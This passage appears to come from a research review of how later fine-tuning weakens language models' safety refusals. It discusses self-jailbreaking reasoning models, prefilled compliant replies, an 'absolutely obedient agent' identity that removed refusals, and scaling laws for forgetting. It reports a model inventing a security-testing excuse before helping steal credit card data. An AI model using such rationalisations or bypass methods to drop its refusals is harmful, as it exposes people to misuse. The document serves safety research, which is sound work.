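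Other studies of maths training found larger losses. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama 3.1 8B after LoRA training on GSM8K, the same model and dataset for which Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a rise of 1.8 points. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, found that training on GSM8K lowered Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 95.5% to 81.0%, averaged over five runs.

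The evidence on specialist models is also mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. One medical model, UltraMedical, was consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Several legal and financial models scored lowest on *TRIDENT* (2025), a safety test for finance, medicine and law. That test compared finished models, so it does not show how much safety each lost in specialist training.

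### Reasoning models

The largest reported losses come from training models to reason at length before they answer. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested models that other developers had trained to reason about subjects such as maths and code. On 313 harmful prompts, attack success rates were below 5% for the starting models and 60% to 95% for the reasoning versions. One series, s1.1, was trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples. Yong and Bach set the threshold for a successful attack at 2 on a five-point scale of harm, much lower than Qi and colleagues did. But the same threshold applied to the starting models, so it cannot explain the whole rise.

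The reasoning models often produced justifications for answering harmful requests instead of refusing. For example, when asked for ways to steal customers' credit card details, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, though the user had not said so. Reasoning of this kind appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful attacks.

Latif and colleagues found a smaller loss of safety when they compared VibeThinker-3B, a model trained heavily for reasoning, with Qwen2.5-3B, the model it came from. VibeThinker gave unsafe responses 15.4% of the time and Qwen 10.5%, across eight responses to each of 200 harmful prompts.

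Writing out its reasoning can itself make a model less safe, so decay doesn't explain all of the gap between chat and reasoning models. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, whose thinking mode users can switch on without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the share of unsafe final answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant for the three smaller models and fell just short of significance for the largest.

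Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, testing 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters. They concluded that models post-trained for reasoning are generally easier to push into unsafe answers than chat models from the same base. They also found that distillation, here meaning fine-tuning a model on reasoning written by a stronger one, systematically weakened safety. In their most striking example, the attack success rate was 7.9% for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and 58.6% for the distilled version. That test added text to each request to encourage the model to comply, so these rates don't measure how the models respond to plain requests.

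This comparison is an imperfect measure of decay. Some of the distilled models started from base models that had never learned to refuse in post-training, so they had no refusal behaviour to lose. Li and colleagues also counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful. On one test, four models that can answer with or without thinking averaged 9.3% unsafe responses without thinking and 16.3% with it, or 10.8% with thinking when counting only the final answers.

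Reasoning training does not have to make a model unsafe. The three safest of the 32 models, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, are all reasoning models. Li and colleagues argue that developers should make safety an explicit goal of post-training and distillation instead of assuming that the model will stay safe.

OLMo 3 is one of the few models for which retention can be calculated within the developer's own pipeline, because its developers published the model at each stage. Latif and colleagues tested these versions on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after the DPO and reinforcement learning that followed. Retention is calculated from these percentages.

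| Version | Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | SORRY-Bench | 39.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.98 |
| Chat | AILuminate | 35.4 | 4.8 | 9.8 | 0.84 |
| Reasoning | SORRY-Bench | 39.0 | 8.9 | 7.6 | 1.04 |
| Reasoning | AILuminate | 35.4 | 13.8 | 15.3 | 0.93 |

The final models kept most of what supervised fine-tuning had added. But the later stages may have included some safety examples, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of unrelated training. The reasoning version was less safe than the chat version from the start, which suggests that much of the difference between them came from what each first learned rather than from later decay.

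### Do instruction datasets teach models to comply?

If the examples in Alpaca and Dolly teach a model always to comply, the loss of refusals is partly learned rather than purely decay. Maths problems are a useful comparison because they also come with answers but cover a much narrower range of requests.

Heimann and Jacob trained Llama 3.2 3B on both kinds of data with the same recipe. The model refused 97.8% of harmful requests after training on GSM8K but only 49.6% after training on Alpaca. This supports the objection, although the datasets also differ in other ways, such as the style of their answers.

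Training on maths data can weaken refusals, as it did in Qwen2.5-3B. Heimann and Jacob also tested that model on harmless requests, and its refusal rate on those fell from 19.8% to 7.3%. The gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests shrank by only two percentage points, from 75.7 to 73.7, so the model had mostly become more likely to answer both kinds of request. This was partly an improvement, since the original model refused too many harmless requests.

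Yong and Bach found a similar shift inside the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model. They identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes complying from refusing, then measured it as the model read harmful requests. After reasoning training, the activity had moved strongly towards compliance. The training data contained none of the common phrases that the model used to excuse harmful requests, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", so a model can evidently become more compliant without seeing examples of the excuses it later makes.

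Compliant examples do not always do much harm either. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.2 1B write new answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then trained it on those answers. The model was far less harmful after this training than after training on the original answers, and one pass through the new Dolly data made it slightly safer than before.

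Fraser and colleagues conclude that refusals weaken because of what is new in the content or format of the answers. Their experiment does not rule out that compliance itself also has an effect, because a model already gives its own answers a high probability, so training on them changes it little, whatever they might teach. It does show that training a model to answer thousands of harmless questions is not enough on its own to remove refusals.

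The compliance objection is therefore partly right. Results from Alpaca and Dolly probably overstate how much refusals would weaken under truly unrelated training, and the maths results are a better guide. Training on raw text would be an even better test, because raw text contains no requests for an assistant to fulfil.

### Could formatting or prompts explain the results?

Meaningless replies can inflate the attack success rate. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study often replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, which explains the apparent jump to 48.7% for Qwen3 4B and makes the 35.8% for Qwen3 8B unreliable. The researchers recommend checking whether responses are coherent before interpreting a safety score.

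Counting missing answers as safe can distort results in the other direction, because a model that runs out of space while thinking has not refused the request. In one of Latif and colleagues' tests, VibeThinker produced a final answer for only 63.8% of prompts. Of those answers, 18.3% were unsafe, but counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%.

Whether training appears to make a model safer or less safe can depend on the test. After GSM8K training, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful prompts, BeaverTails-Intent. Results also vary with the random seed. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on Dolly five times, changing only the seed. After four passes through the data, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%, so a small change in a single training run is weak evidence.

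These problems cast doubt on some figures but cannot explain Qi and colleagues' results. That study's measure counted only the most harmful responses, so a meaningless reply should not have raised it.

The prompt template, the fixed text around a user's request, strongly affects how much safety appears to be lost. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on GSM8K with a plain chat template and tested it with several others. The table shows attack success rates on 400 harmful requests. The trained model's figures are averages over three runs.

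| Template used in the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat template | 2.8% | 11.0% |
| Alpaca's wording in chat format | 4.8% | 20.5% |
| Chat template with Meta's safety prompt | 0% | 1.1% |

A researcher could therefore report a loss of one point or nearly sixteen for the same trained model. The template can't fully explain the loss, because the rate rose in each case where the wording was the same before and after training. With the safety prompt in both training and testing, the rate rose from 0% to 18.1%. Adding that prompt only after training kept the rate near 1%. The model still answered 30.0% of the maths problems correctly, compared with 33.4% under the plain template and 20.3% before training.

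## Is the old behaviour erased or only suppressed?

When a fine-tuned behaviour disappears from a model's output, later training may have erased whatever produced it or only suppressed it. A small repair might restore a suppressed behaviour, but an erased one would have to be taught again from scratch. A safety prompt brought back most of the refusals that Lyu and colleagues' Llama model had lost in maths training, so much of its ability to refuse was apparently still there.

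### Why unrelated data can disturb a behaviour

Whether training on chemistry text weakens refusals depends on the gradients. The gradient of a loss lists how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. A training step on new data moves every weight a little way against the gradient of the new loss:

change in weights = −η × g_new

Here g_new is the gradient of the loss on the new data and η is the learning rate. A small change in the weights alters the loss on the old behaviour by about the old gradient, g_old, times that change, added up over all the weights. Substituting the training step gives:

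change in old loss ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new)

The expression in brackets is a dot product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. If it is negative, the step raises the old loss and weakens the behaviour, whereas a positive value means the step strengthens it. The sign depends only on the gradients, so data on a different subject can still weaken the behaviour. A behaviour that relied on specialised features would weaken less if other data hardly used those features, because its dot products would be close to zero.

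Suppose a model has only two weights, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.4, and performs the old behaviour best when they add up to 1. Its loss on the old behaviour is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which starts at 0.01. The gradient is (−0.2, −0.2), so raising either weight slightly would lower this loss. The table shows one training step on each of two new datasets, with a learning rate of 0.1.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
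| Gradient of the new loss | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Dot product with the old gradient | −0.12 | 0 |
| Old loss predicted by the formula | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| Weights after the step | 0.45 and 0.39 | 0.45 and 0.45 |
| Actual old loss after the step | 0.0256 | 0.0100 |

Dataset A more than doubles the old loss. Dataset B moves the weights further but does not raise that loss, because one weight falls by as much as the other rises and their sum stays at 0.9.

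The prediction for dataset A is slightly too low because the formula leaves out curvature, the change in the gradient as the weights move. Curvature alone can raise the old loss. If both weights start at 0.5, the old loss and its gradient are both zero, so the formula predicts no change. But a step on dataset A lowers the sum of the weights to 0.94 and raises the old loss to 0.0036.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) applies a related argument to safety. Early updates may avoid the directions to which refusals are sensitive, but the curvature of the new task's loss then steers later updates into them. In that analysis, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so training twice as long would do sixteen times as much damage.

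Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested the simpler formula on five Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on test questions it had got wrong, then counted the questions it had previously got right but now missed. Among questions with a negative dot product, they compared the most negative third with the least negative third. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-3B missed 37.9% of the most negative third and none of the least negative third. Nearly all of the 20 combinations of model and test showed a clear gap in the same direction, though for Llama 3.2 3B on medical questions the rates were only 12.6% and 11.1%. These results concern knowledge the models already had, not a behaviour the researchers had taught them.

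### Losing the answer without losing the skill

Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, ran a similar test on a fine-tuned skill. They taught three small base models, with 135 million to 600 million parameters, to label the sentiment of a text with a single token. They trained the models on that task for 600 updates, then trained them for 128 updates to label news stories by topic. The news data contains no examples that demonstrate or contradict the sentiment labels.

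A model can fail the old task because it no longer distinguishes positive from negative texts, or because it gives some other answer altogether. Ruscio and colleagues separated these failures by splitting the loss into two parts:

−log p(correct answer) = −log p(correct answer, given that the model gives an old answer) − log p(any old answer)

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.60 for a favourable review, "negative" 0.30 and everything else 0.10. After the news training, these probabilities are 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90. The model now rarely gives the correct answer, but it distinguishes the two old answers better than before, because "positive" has 80% of their combined probability, up from 67%.

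The real models changed in a similar way. The total probability of the old answers fell in all 18 training runs, while the models' ability to tell those answers apart improved in 16. The clearest cases were three runs of Pythia-410M in which the news task had its own labels. The model's accuracy on sentiment fell to zero, but of the two old answers, it still gave the correct one a higher probability for 63%, 78% and 81% of texts, where guessing would give about 50%.

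This is direct evidence that unrelated training can suppress a fine-tuned skill without erasing it. However, the models were small and the training was short, and some of the ability to recognise sentiment may have come from pretraining. The news task also taught the models to answer with a different set of single-token labels, so it interfered with the old answers more directly than training on raw text would.

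The experiment also showed that the gradient formula has to use the actual change in the weights, not just the current gradient. The models were trained with Adam, a standard optimiser that combines the current gradient with a running average of earlier ones. Ruscio and colleagues reconstructed 13 runs and estimated the effect of each part. Summed over training, the current gradients protected the old answers in every run, while the accumulated earlier gradients made them less likely. A researcher who checked only the current gradient could therefore mistake a harmful step for a harmless one.

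### Two timescales of forgetting

A behaviour that is only suppressed after 128 updates may still be erased after many more. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* followed both suppression and erasure in a small model trained on an artificial grammar, where the researchers knew every rule the model had learned.

A sequence in this grammar starts as one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, each of which is then replaced with another pair, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol at every level had six alternative rules, which worked like synonyms. No pair could come from two different symbols, so a program could work out which rules had produced a finished sequence.

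The researchers trained a model with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. They tracked the deleted rules with two tests:

- The generation probe measures output. The model writes new sequences, and a program counts how often they use deleted rules.
- The representation probe measures internal activity. The researchers take a sequence that uses only kept rules and replace one of them with a deleted synonym. If the model still treats the two as equivalent, its internal activity later in the sequence should hardly change, giving a similarity close to 1.

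At first, about half of the rules in the model's output were ones the researchers had deleted. This share quickly fell almost to zero at every level of the grammar, but the similarity stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training. Between these two drops, the model hardly ever wrote the deleted rules but could still interpret them. When those rules appeared earlier in a sequence, it predicted the final token almost as well as theoretically possible.

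The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate. Adam makes each update roughly as large as the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. If successive updates push a weight in the same direction, it moves about η × *t* in *t* steps, so moving a distance *d* takes about *d*/η steps. If the updates point in random directions, they partly cancel and the weight moves only about η × √*t*, so the same distance takes about (*d*/η)² steps.

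Suppressing the output took time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while degrading the representations took time proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time to suppression but quadruple the time until the representations degrade. Experiments at three learning rates spanning a factor of ten confirmed this scaling.

The researchers concluded that a consistent gradient suppresses the output, while random variation between batches of data slowly damages the representations. In a further test, they changed the loss so that training stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. Use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representations drifted just as before, so the drift did not come from continued suppression. Strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, made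 the representations degrade sooner.

The researchers found a similar separation in ordinary language. They trained a model with about 34 million parameters on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then continued with English alone. The model largely stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal activity still distinguished coherent French sentences from shuffled ones until after step 100, when the distinction began to fade. English and Turkish gave similar results. The separation appeared only in limited cases in Qwen2.5-Coder models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters that were fine-tuned to use particular code formatting.

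These findings all concern pretrained rules, languages and formatting habits, not behaviour taught by fine-tuning. The later training was also related to what it suppressed. Each time the data used a kept rule where a deleted one would also have been valid, training made the deleted rule less likely. Training on chemistry text doesn't consistently make refusals less likely in this way, so any fast suppression of refusals could be weaker.

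The slow drift is probably more relevant to unrelated training, because it requires no conflict between the old and new data. A fine-tuned behaviour may well be vulnerable to it during any sufficiently long run, but it is unclear how long that would take. The grammar model was trained on its rules for a million steps, whereas developers may teach a behaviour with only a few thousand examples.

### Knowledge and instruction-following

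In *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied suppression by training Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on six tasks in turn, including summarising, completing code and solving maths problems. They asked whether the model was losing knowledge or the ability to follow instructions.

To distinguish lost knowledge from a reduced ability to follow instructions, researchers tested the same facts in two forms. The knowledge form was plain text to complete, such as "The capital city of Japan is". The instruction form asked the model to choose from a list of options, so it had to know the answer and also give the right number or letter. After the model was trained on all six tasks, its average accuracy on four general tests had fallen by 10.24 points in the instruction form but risen by 1.93 points in the knowledge form. The model still had the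 facts but had become worse at using them as instructed.

Jiang and colleagues then looked for the internal activity that makes the model carry out a particular instruction. They gave it prompts containing worked examples of a task and recorded the average activity of each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. Next, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the model usually got the task wrong. They replaced one head's activity at a time with its recorded average and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. They selected the ten heads with the largest effect across tasks and added up their recorded activity for each task to get what they call an instruction vector.

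Jiang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly adds new patterns that override old skills instead of erasing them. They report that certain vectors of internal activity changed little while instruction-following declined, and that adding these vectors back restored the skill. On a test of commonsense questions, adding such a vector raised accuracy from 24% to 68% in one demonstration. In another, removing it from a model that was performing well lowered accuracy from 52% to 0%.

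The split between knowledge and instruction-following is better supported than this explanation. An instruction vector carries information about the task, so adding one might help even a model that never had the skill. Reminding the model with worked examples in the prompt after the later training lowered its score by 14.67 points on average. The researchers also tested only one model, and some of its ability to handle instructions may have come from pretraining.

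### Why refusals can collapse and return

Guo and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why refusals collapse after training on 100 harmless examples. They argue that the model's ability to recognise harmful requests stays largely intact, but the link between recognising a request as harmful and refusing it breaks near the model's output.

One study examined the internals of a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on about 10,000 refusals, which had brought its attack success rate to 0%. Training all the model's weights on 100 Alpaca examples raised the rate to 59.6%. This took only 25 updates, from five passes through the examples in batches of 20.

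Researchers traced the change by converting the activity after each layer into scores for possible next tokens, as if the model had to answer at that point. In the original model, the scores for tokens that begin a refusal rose through the later layers and overtook the scores for tokens that begin a compliant answer. After the Alpaca training, the refusal scores still rose, but the compliant scores rose earlier and ended higher.

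Guo and colleagues then copied activity from the original model into the retrained one, one layer at a time, just before it produced the first token of its answer. Copying the final layer's activity restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal tokens, which is unsurprising because that activity almost completely determines the next token. The more informative result is that copying earlier layers had less effect. The retrained model's later layers could evidently turn activity that would have led to a refusal into a preference for complying.

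The retraining also made refusals 11.2 times as sensitive to small changes in the weights of one component of the last layer, compared with only 1.2 times for a set of science questions. This fits the idea that the damage is concentrated near the output.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether conflicting gradients explain the damage. They used two published methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples expected to conflict least with safety. For the ordinary Llama 3.1 chat model, these examples raised the attack success rate to 52.7% or 66.7%, depending on the method, compared with 76.2% for random examples. In one of the six comparisons, the low-conflict examples did more harm than random ones. The researchers conclude that gradient conflict affects how much safety is lost, but that safety can be lost without it.

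The experiment shows that selecting the least conflicting examples in Alpaca gives little protection, but it does not disprove the gradient formula. Those examples may still conflict somewhat, and gradients change as the weights move. One of the methods also measured each example's effect on refusals only indirectly, by comparing the example with the gradient from a set of harmful data.

The lost refusals were easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000 harmless examples. Starting the model's reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also lowered the rate without changing the weights, from 59.6% to 2.1% for the version trained on 10,000 refusals.

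Almost any language model is likely to refuse once its reply begins with an apology, so this last result does not by itself show that safety training survived. But the same phrase worked less well on a version trained on only 256 refusals, where it lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9%. The two versions differed only in their safety training, so some of the effect of the larger set had probably survived.

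### What quick recovery proves

Several other studies have tried to recover a lost ability, but they differ in what they show to have survived. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, use the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance when the underlying knowledge remains. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about those people, and finally about 20,000 new ones.

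Within 150 steps of the final stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To see whether the facts were still there, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model at many points in training, retrained each copy for one pass on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the copy from the end of the final stage.

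The researchers split the people into halves, so the retraining data contained no facts about those in the test. The model must therefore have kept those facts through the final stage of training, but it had learned them in pretraining. The original fine-tuning had added the ability to answer questions about the people, and the researchers taught that ability again with questions about the other half, 50,000 people. The experiment therefore shows that pretrained knowledge survived, but it does not show how much of the fine-tuned behaviour did.

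Zheng and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten examples of refusals then restored the rate to about 99%. The obedient identity was meant to undermine safety, so the loss was not decay under unrelated training.

Recovery without retraining on the lost material is more convincing evidence of suppression. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) restored lost capabilities by changing the prompt. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found that some old facts can return as the new training continues. It fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on invented facts about people and tracked real facts that the model already knew and the training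 data never repeated. Recall of the real facts collapsed before the model had learned many of the invented ones, recovered as it learned them, and later declined slowly.

According to Palit and colleagues, the new training first shifts the internal representations of all facts in a common direction, towards the new answers. This hides the old facts but leaves the differences between their representations mostly intact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift partly reverses. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause lasting loss of the old facts.

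They tested this by removing, from every weight matrix in the main body of the network, the single strongest direction of the change that fine-tuning had made. This edit largely eliminated the collapse, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. In a second experiment, which used new facts about real products, the edit also restored most of the old facts, although recall had never recovered by itself. The edit contained no old facts, so the model must still have stored them. This is strong evidence of suppression, but again it concerns pretrained knowledge.

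The evidence that a fine-tuned behaviour such as refusing is only suppressed is mostly that models relearn it quickly, but this has to be compared with how quickly a model that never had the behaviour learns it. Suppose a chat model loses its refusals and regains them from ten examples. If its base model would need 1,000 examples to do as well, much of the original fine-tuning has survived. If the base model would also need only ten, the quick recovery may just show that refusing is easy to learn, perhaps because pretraining had already taught the model to recognise harmful requests. Without that comparison, the ten-example recoveries reported by Guo and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues show that refusals can be restored with few examples, but not how much of the original safety training remained. The test should also include harmless requests, because a model that refused everything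 would have an attack success rate of 0%.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* compares how quickly a model relearns deleted grammar rules before and after its representations degrade. The researchers retrained the model on the full grammar after it had stopped using the deleted rules but before its representations had degraded. It relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them. When retraining began after the representations had degraded, it relearned only the top-level rules faster than a new network. Similarly, in the bilingual experiment, French returned immediately if retraining began early but much more slowly if it began after the representations had started to degrade.

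A behaviour that recovers slowly may still be only suppressed. In the grammar experiment, longer fine-tuning made the deleted rules slower to relearn, even while the model's representations of them were still intact. Training had kept making those rules less likely, and undoing this took more steps. The lowest-level rules always took longer to relearn than a new network took to learn them.

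## How fast does a behaviour fade as later training accumulates?

Fine-tuned behaviours fade at very different speeds. Llama 3.1 lost most of its refusals in 25 updates on Alpaca, whereas in Jindal and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 kept about half of its gain in instruction-following after training on a billion tokens of news. A developer who knew the usual shape of the decline could test a model near the start of later training and predict its behaviour at the end.

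Researchers make predictions of this kind with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. A scaling law predicts one quantity from others, such as a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Most are power laws, in which the predicted quantity is proportional to a fixed power of an input. If forgetting grew with the amount of training to the power of 0.3, twice as much training would multiply forgetting by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, and ten times as much would roughly double it. With any exponent between 0 and 1, forgetting keeps growing, but each update adds less than the one before.

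### Kalajdzievski's law

Kalajdzievski (2024) published the first scaling law for forgetting in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on two datasets. One was OpenOrca, which contains instructions with answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The other was the raw text of 100 news articles from September 2023, which were too recent for the model to have seen. Each run lasted 260 updates of 32 examples each. All the runs used LoRA, but the rank of the added matrices varied, which changed the number of trained parameters. Rank 8 meant about 20 million and rank 256 about 640 million.

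Kalajdzievski measured forgetting on Wikipedia text. The forgetting score is the average negative log probability that the retrained model gives to the original chat model's next-token predictions. This is a cross-entropy, which is closely related to KL divergence. It mainly measures forgetting of pretrained knowledge, even though the starting model was a chat model.

Comparing the model with its former self can reveal forgetting that ordinary test scores hide. After 200 updates on OpenOrca, a model's accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, had fallen only from 54.1% to 52.0%. But it chose the same answer as the original model only 67.2% of the time, so it was now getting different questions wrong. A model that was bad at something to begin with also has little accuracy to lose, however much its answers change. The cross-entropy score, however, treats every departure from the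 original model as forgetting, including corrected mistakes.

Forgetting rose in a nearly straight line as the model got better at the new data. For OpenOrca, the fitted line was:

forgetting = 2.048 − 1.733 × loss on the new data

Each 0.1 improvement in the loss came with about 0.17 more forgetting when training on OpenOrca and about 0.11 more when training on the news data. Straight-line fits accounted for 94.5% of the variation in forgetting for OpenOrca and 97.4% for news, whatever the rank. Kalajdzievski concluded that a developer who wants a given level of performance on the new data cannot avoid forgetting by stopping early or training fewer parameters.

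The second formula predicts forgetting from the number of updates, *N*, and the number of trained parameters, *P*:

forgetting = s − c × [(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ

This is a shifted power law, because the constant s moves the whole curve up. As *N* or *P* grows, the bracket shrinks, so less is subtracted from s and forgetting rises towards s. For OpenOrca, the published coefficients are s = 0.986, c = 0.00347, a = 388,000, b = 23.6, α = 0.0351, β = 0.147 and ρ = 7.69. For news, they are s = 1.085, c = 0.00297, a = 11,000, b = 97.8, α = 0.0458, β = 0.104 and ρ = 7.60. The table shows the forgetting that the OpenOrca formula predicts.

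| LoRA rank | After 50 updates | After 100 updates | After 200 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 256 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

At rank 8, updates 51 to 100 add 0.09 to the score, and the next 100 add only 0.06. Training 32 times as many parameters for 100 updates does slightly more damage than 200 updates at rank 8. These scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Even the original model would score above zero, because its predictions always carry some uncertainty, and the formula can't give that starting score because it breaks down at *N* = 0.

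This formula accounted for 96.0% of the variation on OpenOrca and 97.7% on news, slightly more than the straight lines. Kalajdzievski also tried other ways of training on OpenOrca, including very high LoRA ranks, training all the weights and training only the top three layers. There the formula still accounted for 87% of the variation, but the straight line accounted for only 19% and underestimated forgetting for some methods. The claim that forgetting depends almost entirely on performance on the new data therefore holds within one family of LoRA runs but not across training methods.

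Kalajdzievski also examined what the rank-8 models wrote, because they had forgotten least. Their accuracy on ARC, tested every 50 updates, fell substantially during training on news but much less during training on OpenOrca, which contains many examples of reasoning. To assess safety, Kalajdzievski read the responses to 50 harmful instructions. The original model refused 32, the news model 24 and the OpenOrca model 16. Neither retrained model refused an instruction that the original had answered.

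The original model's refusal rate looks low for Llama 2 Chat, probably because the prompts were harder to refuse than plain requests. The published examples all end with the start of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is a tutorial", which the model has to continue.

The news result is useful because raw news text contains no examples of an assistant complying or refusing. A quarter of the refusals still disappeared after training on it, so retention was at most 0.75, compared with at most 0.5 after training on OpenOrca. The sample was small, but the model trained on news lost eight refusals and gained none, which is unlikely to be chance.

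### Bethune and colleagues' law

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fitted a law to far more runs. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on web text. They then trained all the weights of each model on 300,000 to 30 million tokens of text from one of twelve domains, such as scientific papers, emails or computer code. In some runs, they used replay, with pretraining text making up as much as 5% of the training mixture. Using every combination of these settings gave 1,500 runs.

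The law predicts how much the loss on pretraining text rises:

rise in loss = A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

Here *D* is the number of tokens of new text, *p* is the share of replay and *N* is now the size of the whole model. The other letters are constants that Bethune and colleagues fitted separately for each domain. *B* measures how effective replay is, since a share *p* reduces forgetting as much as making the model 1 + *Bp* times larger.

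For papers from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, the constants are A = 1,523, B = 544, α = 0.74, β = 0.30 and E = 0.06. Suppose a developer trains the 334-million-parameter model on 3 million tokens of these papers without replay. The calculation is:

- D^β = 3,000,000^0.30 ≈ 87.7
- N^α = 334,000,000^0.74 ≈ 2.03 million
- rise in loss ≈ 1,523 × 87.7 / 2.03 million + 0.06 ≈ 0.126

Ten times as much text doubles D^β and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. The table gives the predicted rise for both amounts of text, with and without replay.

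| New text | No replay | 1% replay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million tokens | 0.126 | 0.077 |
| 30 million tokens | 0.191 | 0.093 |

A rise of 0.126 means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 12% on average (using a geometric mean), and a rise of 0.191 means a fall of about 17%. Ten times as much text therefore increases forgetting by only about half.

Nearly half of the first figure is the constant E, which does not depend on the amount of text. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to the learning rate. Pretraining ends with a very low rate, and further training at a higher one undoes some of the benefit, even on more of the same pretraining text.

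The exponent β ranged across domains from 0.10 for Wikipedia to 0.48 for old books. Ten times as much text would multiply the part of the rise that depends on the amount of text by 1.3 for Wikipedia and 3.0 for old books. Forgetting grew more slowly than the amount of text in every domain.

*D* counts the distinct tokens available, which the model may see many times, so it is only an approximate measure of training length. Bethune and colleagues recorded each result at the point where the model did best on unseen text from the new domain. More text delays that point, so a larger *D* generally means a longer run, but the law does not describe how forgetting changes from update to update within a run.

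The law's average error was 0.49%. When Bethune and colleagues fitted it only to models of up to 334 million parameters and at most 3 million tokens, it predicted the loss of the two larger models on 9 and 30 million tokens with an average error of only 0.83%. However, these are percentages of the whole loss, so the errors are larger relative to the rise in loss. If the loss after training were 3, an error of 0.49% would be about 0.015, more than a tenth of the 0.126 rise in the example.

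*Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a later law that predicts the whole loss curve during continued training, with an adjustment for the share of replay. Like Bethune and colleagues' law, it predicts loss on text.

### Do these laws apply to refusals and instruction-following?

No one appears to have fitted a law for how refusal rates or instruction-following scores change as later training accumulates. The existing laws are a poor substitute. Bethune and colleagues fitted theirs to models that had no post-training, and so had no assistant behaviour to lose.

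Kalajdzievski's model did have such a behaviour, refusal, but the law does not predict how much of it was lost. At rank 8 and 260 updates, the formulas give forgetting of 0.97 for the model trained on news and 0.87 for the one trained on OpenOrca, so the news model had moved further from the original on Wikipedia text. It also did worse on the science questions. But the OpenOrca model lost twice as many refusals, so a law fitted to one kind of forgetting can rank two datasets in the wrong order for another.

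Kalajdzievski also excluded the first 50 updates of every run from the fit, as a warm-up period. Guo and colleagues' models lost most of their refusals in half that many updates.

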